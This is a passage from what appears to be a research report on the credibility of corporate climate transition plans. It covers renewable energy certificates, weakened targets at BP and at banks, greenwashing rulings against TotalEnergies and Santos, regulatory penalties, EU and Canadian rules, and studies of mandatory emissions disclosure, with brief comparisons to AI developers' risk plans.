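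Suppose that Tarn uses 800,000 megawatt-hours a year from a grid that emits half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. This gives its Scope 2 emissions of 0.4 million tonnes. Tarn's plan says that wind power will save 0.3 million tonnes by 2030. Instead of signing a contract that gets a new wind farm built, Tarn buys 600,000 certificates from an old hydroelectric dam at an invented price of €1 each. Its figures for 2030 are then:

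| Million tonnes a year | Market-based | Location-based |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 2 in 2025 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Scope 2 in 2030 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Scopes 1 and 2 in 2030 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Cut since 2025 | 25% | 17.5% |

The dam would have produced the same electricity without Tarn's €600,000, so no power station burns less coal. Tarn still reports meeting its 25% target. EU rules against counting offsets towards a target would not prevent this, because certificates change how a company calculates its Scope 2 emissions and are not offsets.

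In *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022) measured how much these certificates affect the emissions cuts reported by companies with validated targets. The companies' combined Scope 2 emissions from 2015 to 2019 fell fast enough for a 1.5°C path when certificates were counted, but barely fast enough to keep warming well below 2°C when they were not. The researchers estimated that if the companies kept relying on certificates to the same extent, 42% of their promised Scope 2 cuts would not happen in the real world. That estimate relies on earlier research suggesting that companies' certificate purchases rarely lead to new renewable generation. It would be too high if the purchases do pay for new wind or solar farms.

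More recent data still show a gap between the two methods. Median Scope 2 emissions in the S&P 500 fell by 59% between 2021 and 2025 under the market-based method and by 39% under the location-based one, according to *Emission Impossible*, EIN Presswire's summary of a report by The Conference Board, a business research group. Trellis' *Steeper corporate emissions cuts needed by 2030 to keep Paris Agreement alive* (2026) reported that standalone certificates also weaken the pledges of 51 of the world's largest companies.

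The location-based figure can also mislead. If Tarn paid for a new wind farm, its location-based emissions would barely change, because one wind farm has little effect on a grid's average. Schüder and colleagues' results therefore can't show which companies bought cheap certificates and which financed new renewable power. To tell them apart, an investor would need to know what kind of contract each company signed.

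### Companies that weakened their targets

A company that expects to miss a target can also change it before the deadline. For its November 2026 report, Net Zero Tracker checked whether the world's 50 largest listed companies had weakened their interim milestones, covered fewer emissions with their targets or turned a commitment into an aspiration. Changes that weakened targets outnumbered those that strengthened them. Most of the weakening changes dated from 2024 or later and were concentrated among financial institutions and oil and gas companies. The tracker's summary gives no counts, so the size of the imbalance is unclear.

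BP is a well-documented case. In February 2020 the company said it aimed to reach net zero by 2050 or sooner. That August it published a plan to produce 40% less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019, not counting its stake in the Russian company Rosneft, and to raise low-carbon investment tenfold to about $5 billion a year. A promise to produce less was unusually concrete, because it would also cut BP's Scope 3 emissions. BP's announcements then changed the plan twice:

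| Announced | Oil and gas production planned for 2030 (million barrels of oil equivalent a day) | Change from about 2.6 million in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | about 1.6 | –40% |
| February 2023 | about 2.0 | –25% |
| February 2025 | 2.3 to 2.5 | –4% to –12% |

BP announced the first change alongside a record annual profit of about $28 billion, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices. By the second, an activist investor, Elliott Management, had built a stake in the company, and BP's shares had done worse than its rivals'. The 2025 strategy raised spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year. It cut planned spending on low-carbon and other transition businesses by more than $5 billion a year, to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion. Murray Auchincloss, then chief executive, said BP had gone "too far, too fast".

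BP replaced its 2030 production target before the deadline, so it did not miss the target. Researchers who check 2030 targets in 2031 will find the 40% cut only if they go back to the 2020 announcement. BP also kept its ambition for 2050, so a 2025 count of companies with net zero targets would still have included it. The original plan might also have cut the world's emissions by less than it cut BP's, because the company expected to sell some of its oil and gas fields and a buyer could have kept producing from them.

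The case does not establish that BP was insincere in 2020. The company had published a numerical target, a date and a budget, and it reversed course publicly when prices and shareholders' demands changed. This is closer to a broken commitment than to greenwashing, though the difference matters little for the climate.

TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026*, published in October 2026, found that 36 large banks had also reduced their ambition overall during the previous three years, and that some had cancelled commitments, targets and policies. It assessed the banks using 72 indicators and a separate test of their targets for the industries they lend to. Banks set the most sector targets in 2022 and 2023 and have set far fewer since. In 2026, none of the banks that the centre had assessed over the three years set a new target for 2030.

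That last finding is weaker evidence of a retreat than the cancellations are. Most of the banks already had targets for cars, electricity, oil and gas, and steel, and a bank choosing a new target in 2026 might reasonably pick a later year than 2030. But few had covered chemicals, food or diversified mining, so they still had industries left to set targets for.

It is uncertain how much the banks' retreat will add to emissions. ECGI's *When corporate climate promises don't match the numbers* describes research by the economist Marcin Kacperczyk on 22 global banks that had made net zero commitments through the SBTi. The banks reduced lending to high-emission companies. Those companies cut their investment and debt but hardly cut their emissions, and instead improved softer aspects of their environmental and social profile. If the banks' commitments had little effect on borrowers' emissions,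 dropping them may not raise emissions much.

### Evidence that most commitments have lasted

Net Zero Tracker's wider count suggests that companies are not abandoning their targets in large numbers, despite widely reported retreats. Among 4,062 governments and companies, 92% had the same or a similar target status in 2026 as in 2025. The share of large listed companies with a net zero target fell from 52% to 51% in the US, where political opposition to net zero is strongest, and rose from 23% to 28% in China.

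The 92% figure is reassuring about outright abandonment but is much weaker evidence about whether targets were weakened. Just under half of the 4,062 are companies, and the rest are countries, regions and cities. Target status is also a coarse measure because, as the tracker points out, a company can keep its net zero pledge while dropping the milestones that would get it there. The tracker's analysis of the 50 largest companies was designed to find such changes, but they may be less common among smaller companies that attract less political pressure.

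A broader survey also found that more companies had strengthened their commitments than weakened them. DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* cites a PwC analysis of over 4,000 companies that report to CDP, which found that 84% had kept or raised their commitments (37% had raised them) and 16% had scaled them back. Both this survey and the tracker's analysis could be accurate, because very large banks and oil companies are not typical of the companies that report to CDP. The PwC sample also leaves out companies that have stopped reporting.

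Evidence on whether companies are meeting their current targets is more mixed. About 67% of the companies in PwC's analysis reported that they were on track to meet their targets for operational emissions. But the Conference Board found that 58% of S&P 500 companies with a Scope 1 target had reported flat or rising emissions since 2021. Some of that may be a rebound from the pandemic, and a company can be behind for several years and still meet a 2030 target. In a Conference Board poll, only 24% of corporate sustainability executives were confident about most of their targets, and the most common answer was that some were on track and others uncertain. ESG Dive (2025) reported another analysis, which found that just 16% of the world's 4,000 largest companies were on track for net zero operations by 2050.

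A much smaller share of companies is on track for 2050 than for their own nearer goals. Companies can often meet a near-term target by saving energy or buying renewable power. To reach net zero, most heavy emitters will have to replace expensive equipment, and the studies of plans found that few had disclosed a budget for this.

### What outcomes can establish that plan scores cannot

A plan's score reflects only what the company had promised when the plan was assessed. BP's 2020 plan gave far more detail than most, but a high score for it would have been out of date within three years. Assessors need later evidence to tell whether a company keeps a commitment once it becomes expensive. AI developers have also revised their published commitments, so one-off scores of AI risk plans have the same limit.

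Outcomes can also show that a target was too easy, for example when a company meets it in the same year an outside body approves it. An assessor who reads only the plan could easily mistake progress the company has already made for work it still plans to do.

Researchers can also use outcomes to test the scores. They could pair companies that scored high in 2020 with low scorers of similar size, industry and past emissions, and compare how far each had cut its emissions by 2025. If the high scorers did no better, investors would have little reason to rely on the scores as forecasts. TPI's own evidence is still tentative. Dietz and Hastreiter found a clearer link between good climate management and later setting a net zero target than between setting a target and a later fall in emissions.

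Such a test needs complete and consistent data, which companies have not supplied voluntarily. Lu and colleagues could not find an outcome for 31% of the companies with 2020 targets, and the World Benchmarking Alliance could not use the emissions figures of 48% of its sample. A law that required companies to report every year against their original targets would supply much of the missing data, even if it did not make the targets more ambitious.

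## Findings of courts and regulators on misleading climate plans

Studies of outcomes can take ten years to show whether a company kept a promise. A court or regulator can rule on a climate claim sooner, and can question managers about how they arrived at it. But judges usually decide only whether a statement was likely to mislead its audience, which is a narrower question than assessors consider. A company can have a weak plan without misleading anyone.

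### What the law tests

If Tarn Cement described its 10% target accurately, it would be honest about a poor plan. It would mislead the public only if it also put up billboards promising "cement for a 1.5°C world".

Under EU consumer law, a claim is unlawful if it is likely both to deceive the average consumer and to affect what they buy. A company can break this rule by leaving something out, even if everything it publishes is true. Laws that protect investors work in a similar way, but judges consider a reader who is interested in the company's shares and probably knows its reports.

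Promises about 2050 are harder to judge because nobody can know yet whether they are true. A court can still examine the impression a promise gives, or the evidence the company had for it at the time. A Paris court ruled against TotalEnergies because of the impression its advertising gave. An Australian court examined both the impression Santos gave and the grounds for its targets, and ruled for the company.

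### The judgment against TotalEnergies

In May 2021 the French oil company Total renamed itself TotalEnergies and ran a large publicity campaign. Greenpeace France, Friends of the Earth France and Notre Affaire à Tous sued the company and its French retail subsidiary in March 2022. They challenged 44 communications, which they said contained misleading claims on three subjects:

- the group's "ambition" to reach carbon neutrality by 2050 and to be "a major player" in the energy transition
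- the benefits of fossil gas, such as being cheap and an essential complement to renewable energy
- biofuels, which the company said cut carbon dioxide emissions by at least half compared with fossil fuels

The Paris Judicial Court (2025) gave its judgment on 23 October 2025. It was the first time a court had held a major oil and gas company accountable for greenwashing its climate strategy, according to Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025). The court went through the communications one by one, with these results:

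| Subject | Communications | Disputed claim absent | Claim present, but not sales material | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon neutrality and the transition | 30 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Fossil gas | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Biofuels | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 24 | 17 | 3 |

Jones Day's *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025) emphasises that only three of the 44 communications were misleading. The count is correct, though the law firm appears to have acted for TotalEnergies. But the court considered whether a communication was misleading in only those three cases. It did not find the other 41 accurate, and it never decided whether the claims about gas and biofuels were true.

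The court excluded many of the communications because the EU's consumer rules cover only those directly connected with promoting or selling a product. It treated posts about the new name, extracts from climate reports and a public defence of two oil projects as information about the group. The three communications that the rules did cover were on the subsidiary's sales website, one of them on a page listing five good reasons to choose the company.

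TotalEnergies argued that "ambition" expressed only a hope. The court said that consumers would not distinguish an ambition from a commitment. It then considered what consumers would understand by carbon neutrality. The group had linked the term to the climate challenge and to a collective effort "together with society", which the court read as a reference to the Paris Agreement. According to scientific work aligned with that agreement, fossil fuel production needs to fall, and the International Energy Agency's 2021 net zero scenario includes no new oil and gas fields beyond those already committed. TotalEnergies had not told consumers that it had its own scenario, in which it would continue to invest in oil and gas. The court held that this omission was likely to mislead them.

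The court's reasoning about purchases is weaker. TotalEnergies presented a survey in which French consumers said price decided their choice of energy. The court accepted that price still mattered, but held that the claims had "manifestly" changed consumers' behaviour because environmental qualities increasingly influenced their choices. It cited no evidence of such a change, and Hogan Lovells' *The concept of greenwashing in light of the Paris Judicial Court’s judgment* found this part of the judgment less convincing.

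TotalEnergies had said that independent third parties had validated its route to 2050, but the court expressly refused to judge how realistic that route was. According to an unofficial English translation of the judgment, the truth of the company's scenario was "not for the court to assess". The court also declined to search the communications for any that might imply a strategy consistent with 1.5°C, because the campaigners had worded that complaint too loosely for the company to answer. The ruling is therefore not evidence that the 2050 plan will fail. TotalEnergies might have avoided liability by stating alongside its claim that it had its own scenario and would keep investing in oil and gas.

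The court ordered the company to:

- remove the one misleading text still online, or pay €10,000 for each day of delay, for up to 180 days
- display a link to the court's decision on the sales website's home page for 180 days
- pay each of the three groups €8,000 in damages, and €15,000 between them for legal expenses

The court refused the groups' request to make TotalEnergies attach climate warnings and production forecasts to its future advertising. *Total Energies found to have engaged in misleading commercial practices*, an entry in the law firm Peters & Peters' enforcement tracker, lists the case as closed, which is weak evidence that there was no appeal.

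### The challenge to Santos's net zero roadmap

An Australian case came closer to testing a plan itself. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a shareholder advocacy group, sued the gas producer Santos in August 2021. ACCR told Bloomberg that the case was the first anywhere to challenge the validity of a company's net-zero plan. The court dismissed it (Bloomberg, *Landmark Greenwashing Case Against Gas Producer Santos Dismissed*, 2026).

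Santos had told investors that it would cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 26–30% by 2030 and reach net zero by 2040. The targets left out Scope 3 emissions. ACCR alleged that Santos had presented the targets as a clear and credible plan without reasonable grounds. According to Allens' *ACCR v Santos* (2026), it also alleged that Santos had not disclosed important assumptions, including the exclusion of emissions from future oil and gas exploration and from making "blue" hydrogen, which comes from natural gas with carbon capture. Santos's roadmap also relied on what ACCR called speculative offsetting, such as expanded carbon capture and storage.

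On 17 February 2026, in *Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility v Santos Limited* (2026), Justice Markovic of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed all of ACCR's claims and ordered it to pay Santos's costs. Her reasoning depended heavily on who she took Santos's audience to be. Mondaq's *How Will This End?* describes that audience as a large and varied group of investors, interested in climate change but without scientific training. These investors would know that burning gas emits greenhouse gases, so they would take "clean fuel" to mean cleaner than coal. They would also know that a company can reach a long-term goal in several ways and may have to change course.

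The court treated the targets as statements about the future, so Santos needed reasonable grounds for them but did not have to prove that it would succeed. ACCR argued that Santos therefore had to produce evidence of those grounds, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The judge gave weight to how the company had set its targets and to its warnings about technology, markets and regulation, according to the Australian law journal LSJ. She accepted that the 2040 target was a prediction of what Santos could do "if markets, technologies and regulatory regimes emerge as anticipated". Santos had called its plans "realistic and doable". She held that a reasonable investor would not take this as a promise of certainty, given the 20-year horizon, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

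Tarn's carbon capture unit shows how such a test could work. If Tarn had an engineering study, a cost estimate and a pipeline developer's timetable when it announced the unit, it would probably have had reasonable grounds, even though nobody had built the pipeline. If its engineers had told the board that no pipeline could open before 2042, it would not have had reasonable grounds to promise the savings by 2035. The sentence in Tarn's plan would be the same in both cases, and only internal documents would reveal the difference.

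The trial did produce internal evidence of this sort. Rigzone's *Santos Wins in Greenwashing Case by ACCR* reports that ACCR's co-chief executive, Brynn O'Brien, said Santos's own witnesses had exposed "reverse-engineering" of emissions figures to meet demands from the chief executive. Santos replied that its reporting was transparent and accurate, and that it had since built the Moomba carbon capture project it promised in 2020. Working backwards from a target can be proper, and companies that set targets from a 1.5°C path do it, but it becomes a problem if managers adjust the estimates until the measures appear to add up. O'Brien was speaking for the losing side, and the judge did not find that Santos had broken the law.

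ACCR has appealed the Federal Court's Santos decision, Williamson (2026) reported on 18 March. ACCR (2026) argues that the judgment sets the standard for climate commitments well below what investors expect, and leaves investors to investigate the assumptions behind each claim. An appeal court could take a stricter view, so other companies can't yet treat the ruling as settled law.

### Why the companies got different results

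TotalEnergies lost its case over a claim made to household customers on a sales page, while Santos won a case about claims made to investors in annual reports and presentations. The Paris court that ruled against TotalEnergies would probably have excluded investor claims like those from its case. A company could therefore publish the same net zero sentence in an advertisement and an investor report, and break the law only with the advertisement.

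The two courts also treated context differently. The Paris court found that the company's climate reports did not make up for advertisements that failed to mention its scenario. In Sydney, the judge expected investors to know the surrounding pages, which helped Santos. The Australian approach lets a company defend an ambitious headline with careful qualifications later in the document, which is acceptable for professional investors but harder on small shareholders.

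The Santos ruling also lets companies support distant promises with less evidence than near ones. Nobody can reasonably expect firm evidence about technology in 2040, so modest evidence may be enough. Clifford Chance's *Australian court dismisses Santos greenwashing case* (2026) adds that the court considered the statements consistent with industry practice. Industry practice is a lenient standard because, according to the benchmarks, most companies in high-emitting industries publish little about how they will fund their plans.

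An investor cannot learn from either result whether the plan would meet TPI's or CDP's criteria. The same problem could arise with AI risk plans, because a developer that publishes a weak plan with plenty of caveats may not mislead anyone.

### KLM and claims about offsets

The Amsterdam District Court ruled in March 2024 that the Dutch airline KLM had misled consumers in 15 of 19 advertisements. Some claims, such as references to a "more sustainable future", were too vague. Others suggested that passengers could reduce a flight's impact by paying for tree planting. The court found no sufficiently direct link between the payment and the flight's emissions, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Stop in the Name of Law* (2026), a campaign group's survey of litigation over offsets. KLM had already stopped using the advertisements, and the court did not order it to publish a correction.

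Courts have been similarly sceptical of offset claims about products. In August 2025 a Frankfurt court barred Apple from calling its watch "CO2 neutral". Apple had based the claim partly on a eucalyptus plantation in Paraguay, on land leased only until 2029. These rulings concern whether carbon credits can justify a claim about a flight or a watch, so they are weak evidence of whether the seller has a good plan to cut its own emissions.

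The KLM case may still have had a wider effect. Carbon Market Watch links it to a European enforcement action in which 21 airlines agreed to change their environmental marketing. But consumer groups had complained about airlines in 2023, before the Dutch ruling, so the action might have happened anyway.

### What regulators have penalised

Regulators have imposed their largest greenwashing penalties on investment firms, mostly for saying that a fund excluded certain investments or that managers considered environmental factors when this was not consistently true. Fewer cases concern a company's plan for its own emissions. The examples below are not a complete list.

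| Date | Company | Authority that brought the case | Disputed claim | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Funds** | | | | |
| Sep 2023 | DWS | US Securities and Exchange Commission | Use of environmental and social factors in investing | $19 million |
| Aug 2024 | Mercer Super | Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) | Exclusions in "sustainable" pension options | A$11.3 million |
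| Sep 2024 | Vanguard | ASIC | Screening of an "ethically conscious" bond fund | A$12.9 million |
| Mar 2025 | Active Super | ASIC | Investments the fund said it had ruled out | A$10.5 million |
| Apr 2025 | DWS | Frankfurt prosecutors | The firm's sustainability credentials | €25 million |
| **Products** | | | | |
| Apr 2022 | Walmart | US Federal Trade Commission | Textiles sold as bamboo | $3 million |
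| Apr 2022 | Kohl's | US Federal Trade Commission | Textiles sold as bamboo | $2.5 million |
| **Company plans and projects** | | | | |
| Jan 2023 | Black Mountain Energy | ASIC | A gas project with net zero emissions | A$39,960 |
| Nov 2025 | JBS USA | New York attorney general | Net zero by 2040 | $1.1 million |

The JBS case is the most relevant to transition plans. The attorney general alleged in 2024 that the meat company had no viable plan for its net zero pledge. JBS settled and agreed to describe net zero by 2040 as a goal rather than a pledge, but the settlement did not require it to cut emissions any faster. No court decided whether the company had a viable plan.

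Regulators can prove that a fund misdescribed its holdings more easily than they can prove that a long-term climate promise was misleading. If a pension fund says it excludes coal, a regulator can compare its exclusion list with the shares it holds. To challenge a promise about 2040, the regulator has to work out what managers knew and argue that it did not justify the forecast. By the same logic, a developer's promise to test every AI model before release would be easier to enforce than a promise to keep risks acceptable.

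Advertising regulators often impose no fine. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority has ordered companies such as Shell and Lufthansa to change or withdraw misleading claims, but it can't fine them. In August 2026, a South African advertising appeals committee upheld a ruling against a TotalEnergies diesel claim (Zandile, 2026, *What the TotalEnergies appeal ruling tells us about misleading environmental adverts*). The appeal was unrelated to the Paris case. The company had evidence of a 3.6% cut in carbon dioxide from tests on one Volkswagen model. The committee accepted that the evidence existed but found that the claim's broad wording could still mislead.

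Britain's competition regulator can now fine a company up to £300,000 or 10% of its global turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking consumer law. Australia's consumer regulator has challenged a claim about the future in its case against Australian Gas Networks, which had advertised that gas would become renewable within a generation. The case was still before the court when Carbon Market Watch published its survey in August 2026.

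### The EU's new rule on claims about the future

Directive (EU) 2024/825, which EU countries have had to apply since 27 September 2026, brings consumer law closer to judging plans. A company that makes an environmental claim about its future performance, such as "net zero by 2050", must now base it on clear, objective, public and verifiable commitments. They have to be part of a detailed and realistic implementation plan that includes:

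- measurable targets with deadlines
- whatever else is needed to carry the plan out, such as allocated resources
- regular checks by an independent expert, whose findings consumers can read

If Tarn advertised its 2050 target, it would need more than the figures in its emissions table. Its €600 million budget would help, but covers only ten years. Tarn pays for assurance of its statements, but the expert would have to check the plan itself and publish the findings. The hardest condition to meet would be that the plan is "realistic", because Tarn depends on a pipeline that nobody has built. The Paris court declined to assess TotalEnergies' scenario, but a court applying the directive may have to decide whether a plan like Tarn's is realistic, or at least whether an expert had good reason to say so.

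Many current claims would probably fail a strict reading of the new rule, since EY and the World Benchmarking Alliance both found that most companies do not say how they will pay for their plans. But these studies cover companies around the world, many of which don't advertise to European consumers, so they don't show how many companies would break the rule.

The directive applies only to commercial communications to consumers, and its definition of an environmental claim excludes statements that the law requires. A company can therefore publish a weak plan in a compulsory report without meeting this test, and the directive does not require a plan from a company that makes no claim about the future. If companies choose and pay the independent experts, the experts may be reluctant to call a client's plan unrealistic.

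The Paris court quoted the directive's new provisions before they applied and said that national courts should avoid interpreting existing law in a way that would undermine them, but it did not apply the directive's test. Hogan Lovells points out that TotalEnergies lost because it had failed to mention its own scenario, not because it lacked the kind of plan the directive requires. The judgment may be stricter than the directive, since a company could have a detailed and verified plan and still mislead consumers about how the plan differs from the scientific advice. The directive has applied too briefly for a contested case to have gone through a full trial.

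### How much enforcement can reveal

The proportion of successful cases is a poor guide to how many climate claims are misleading, because campaigners and regulators choose which claims to challenge and companies can settle cases they expect to lose. If 1,000 companies advertised net zero targets and campaigners sued the five with the worst claims and won four cases, the 80% success rate would be almost no evidence about the other 995. Some companies may have avoided court only because they are less well known than TotalEnergies.

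Small penalties may not deter misleading claims either. Suppose an advertisement brings Tarn an extra €2 million in profit and has a 2% chance of leading to a successful case. A fine would have to exceed €100 million to make the claim unprofitable on average (0.02 × €100 million = €2 million). If Tarn's turnover were €600 million, the maximum British fine, 10% of turnover, would be €60 million, and a 2% chance of paying it would cost Tarn only €1.2 million on average. By comparison, TotalEnergies had to pay the three groups €39,000 in total.

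This calculation leaves out legal costs and damage to a company's reputation, which may matter more than the fine. EnergyAustralia was sued over a "carbon neutral" energy product that relied on offsets. When it settled in May 2025, it apologised to customers and said it would phase the product out. Several large companies also left Climate Active, the government-backed scheme that had certified such claims, and the scheme's closure was announced in July 2026.

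Cases are slow, however. The Paris judgment came more than three and a half years after the groups sued, when two of the three misleading texts were already offline. The Santos case took four and a half years, almost a quarter of the time between the company's 2020 announcement and its 2040 deadline.

### Whether legal risk makes companies go quiet

Companies can also respond to enforcement by saying less. TotalEnergies told the court that it had deleted most of the disputed messages from its websites since the lawsuit began. Consumer law is meant to get misleading claims removed, but companies may also withhold accurate information, which is known as greenhushing. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has done this.

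Canada provides the strongest evidence of the effect. In June 2024 it amended its Competition Act to require companies to support claims about the environmental benefits of their business with "adequate and proper" evidence, obtained by an internationally recognised method. Penalties could reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. From June 2025 private groups could also ask the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring cases.

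As the law came into force, the Pathways Alliance, a group of six large oil sands producers, removed almost everything from its website and social media accounts, including information about its proposed carbon capture network. It blamed uncertainty about the new rules. In 2025 Royal Bank of Canada dropped a target of C$500 billion in sustainable finance, and CPP Investments, which manages the national pension fund, dropped its commitment to net zero by 2050. Both cited legal changes, although the bank also cited problems with how it had measured progress.

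The timing makes it very likely that the law caused the Pathways Alliance to delete its material. It is less clear how much useful information the public lost. The Competition Bureau was already investigating the alliance's advertising, so some of the claims may have been misleading. Oil companies had also opposed the law and had an interest in making its effects look severe. The bank and the pension investor acted when many North American financial institutions were retreating from climate commitments for political reasons, so the law may have been a convenient explanation.

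Some companies have also kept reporting under legal pressure. TotalEnergies published a climate report every year from 2022 to 2025, while its case was before the court. Santos developed a new Climate Transition Action Plan during its own case, and last year shareholders backed it with over 85% of the votes cast. Net Zero Tracker also counted more implementation plans among companies with net zero targets in 2026 than in 2025. Companies could still be greenhushing if they removed the most specific promises from the plans they published, and one study of plan reports found signs of greenhushing among financial firms.

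Legal risk therefore probably silences some companies, particularly in advertising and voluntary pledges. There is much less evidence that it makes them abandon climate reporting altogether. The risk of silence is probably greatest when a law combines high penalties with a vague standard, as many companies thought Canada's did. No one could say with confidence which methods counted as internationally recognised under that law.

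The Canadian government accepted much of this criticism. In its November 2025 budget, it said that parts of the law were creating uncertainty for investors and leading some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. Bill C-15, which implemented the budget, removed the requirement for an internationally recognised method and ended private groups' right to bring cases under the new greenwashing provisions. Companies must still be able to substantiate their claims, and the Competition Bureau can still act against them. If the stricter rules were the main reason for the silence, the Pathways Alliance and others should now resume publishing specific information, and if they don't, other motives probably mattered more.

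## Before-and-after studies of compulsory plans and disclosure

Most of the evidence so far comes from voluntary plans, but the prediction about safety-washing is about plans that AI developers would be legally required to publish. Governments have already imposed several comparable duties. Large companies have reported under the EU's sustainability rules for two years. British and American laws have required companies to publish their emissions, and French and American laws have required them to write plans to cut pollution.

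### The first two years of EU reports

EFRAG's *State of Play 2025* (2025) reviewed 656 sustainability statements for 2024, the first year under the rules, and *State of Play 2026* (2026) reviewed 905 for 2025. A company without a climate transition plan can comply by saying it has none, so the reviews show how many companies claimed to have one once they had to answer. The share was 55% for 2024 and 69% for 2025.

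The sample changed considerably between the two years, and only 554 companies appeared in both. France supplied the most statements in the first review and Sweden in the second, while Norway's share rose from 2% to 7%. But the proportion declaring a plan also rose by 14 percentage points among the 554 companies, so newcomers do not explain the increase. Some companies probably wrote a plan during the year, and others may have started calling their existing measures a plan.

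Part of the rise could also come from how EFRAG read the statements, because it used a generative AI tool that it improved between the two reviews. In 2026 its staff checked the tool's answers by hand for 5% of the statements, about 45, and accepted its answers to a question if they found fewer than three major errors and fewer than five minor ones. A question could therefore pass with two major errors, a rate of about 4%, but with a sample that small the true rate could be as high as about 15%. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, so the tool is unlikely to have produced the whole 14-point rise.

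It is harder to say how much of the 69% is due to the law. EY's *CSRD Barometer 2026* (2026) points out that only large listed companies had to report, and only in countries that had written the EU directive into national law. Many others reported voluntarily. EFRAG also reviewed only externally assured statements in English that it could find by 20 April 2026, which left 905 of about 1,900. Companies that pay for assurance without having to, or publish early, are probably better prepared than the rest. There is no matching figure for the same companies before the rules applied, and no comparison group of similar exempt companies.

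The results on 1.5°C alignment are not directly comparable from one year to the next because they measure different things. In the first review, about 70% of companies said their near-term targets for Scopes 1 and 2 were compatible with 1.5°C. In the second, 57% said this of both their near-term and long-term targets, and EFRAG had widened the question to include Scope 3. The 70% comes from a manual check of 50 companies, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. It is also hard to reconcile with the same check's finding that 16% of companies had incompatible targets and 34% had no clear near-term target, because the three figures add up to 120%. In both years EFRAG recorded what companies claimed and, unlike TPI, did not compare their targets with a sector path.

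EFRAG found that in the first year, few companies fully explained the components listed in its draft guidance, and most did not set out clear targets, measures and funding. It cited a logistics company as an early example of better practice because the company had quantified what each measure would save and stated its capital spending on the relevant ones. The 2026 review reports that 98% of companies had at least one climate target and 63% linked executives' pay to sustainability, though not necessarily to emissions, but it does not report how many had funded their plans. Under these rules, as with voluntary plans, companies were much more likely to publish a target than to explain how they would reach it.

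The common standard has made the reports easier to compare in some respects. All the statements for 2024 had the same broad structure, and most companies used the standard's list of topics. But the transition plans in them still varied widely in format and content, so an investor could struggle to compare two companies' plans.

### British companies after 2013

EFRAG's reviews can't show whether disclosure changed what companies did. To find out, researchers have compared companies that a law covers with similar ones that it doesn't, using difference-in-differences, the method described earlier for voluntary targets. The method works better for laws because companies can rarely choose whether a law applies to them, but an unrelated event that affects only one group can still distort the result.

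Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) used this method in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* to study a 2013 British law. The law required listed companies to publish their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports, along with a ratio of emissions to some measure of activity, such as sales. The study compared 24 British companies with about 100 listed companies elsewhere in western Europe from 2009 to 2018. Most of the companies were manufacturers.

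The researchers did not have to rely on those reports, because large factories in Europe already had to submit verified emissions figures to the EU's emissions trading system, which makes companies pay for what they emit. The researchers traced each factory to its owner and added up each company's emissions, so their figures came from the same source and were measured in the same way before and after the law.

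Scope 1 emissions at the British companies fell by about 8% compared with the others. Emissions divided by sales or by production costs fell by 10 to 13%. The companies' gross margins, the share of sales left after production costs, did not change significantly, so the cuts probably cost little.

This result is surprising because the law produced little new information. Anyone could already look up a factory's emissions in the trading system's public register, and more than two-thirds of the British companies had answered CDP's questionnaire. The law mainly required each company to report its total emissions in a document that its shareholders read. Downar and colleagues describe a possible "pillory" effect, in which managers cut emissions because they expect customers, employees and investors to hold a high figure against them.

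Emissions at the British companies fell soon after the law took effect and stayed lower for about two years, but then the gap between them and the other companies closed. Managers may have run out of cheap emissions cuts, or people may have stopped paying attention to the figures, and the comparison can't show which. The other companies may also have caught up for reasons of their own, in which case the law would have brought forward cuts that were coming anyway.

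The 8% also depends on several choices by the researchers:

- They left out factories that had closed or shut temporarily, on the assumption that the law had not caused this. With those factories included, the estimated cut rises to as much as 26%.
- The two groups were already diverging four years before the law. Starting the comparison a year later gives a cut of between 5% and 10%.
- They counted only Scope 1 emissions at European sites. A company could have lowered this figure by closing its own power plant and buying electricity instead, or by moving production to another continent.

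The average also gives small and large emitters equal weight. The typical British company in the study emitted about 47,000 tonnes a year, but a few very large emitters raised the mean to about 808,000, so an average cut of 8% per company doesn't mean the group's total emissions fell by 8%. Companies with more factories, more foreign emissions and more lines of business cut their emissions less, which suggests the total may have fallen by less.

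Other estimates for the same law are higher. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, put the cut at about 16%. They used companies' voluntary answers to CDP and estimates from private data providers, which are less reliable than verified factory data. But Downar and colleagues also reported a larger cut, of 14 to 18%, in an earlier version of their paper. British companies probably reduced their emissions in response to the law, but the most careful estimate of the cut is one of the smallest.

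### American power plants and the reporting threshold

Since 2010 a US programme has required facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes them. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) compared power plants that had to report with plants that did not. Emission rates fell by 7% at the reporting plants, and by more at those owned by listed companies.

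However, some companies owned plants on both sides of the threshold. Emissions rose by at least 25% at some small plants exempt from reporting, according to *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), NBER's summary of the study. When Yang and colleagues looked at whole companies instead of individual plants, they no longer found a reduction. They interpret this as strategic behaviour by companies with both kinds of plant.

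The shift may have been small in tonnes. An exempt plant emits less than 25,000 tonnes a year, so a 25% rise adds at most about 6,000, while a 7% cut at a plant emitting a million tonnes would save 70,000. Increases at exempt plants would cancel out such a saving only if the company had many of them or made smaller cuts at its large plants. The finding still matters for the design of reporting laws, because a company that reports on only some of its sites can improve its published record without improving its overall conduct.

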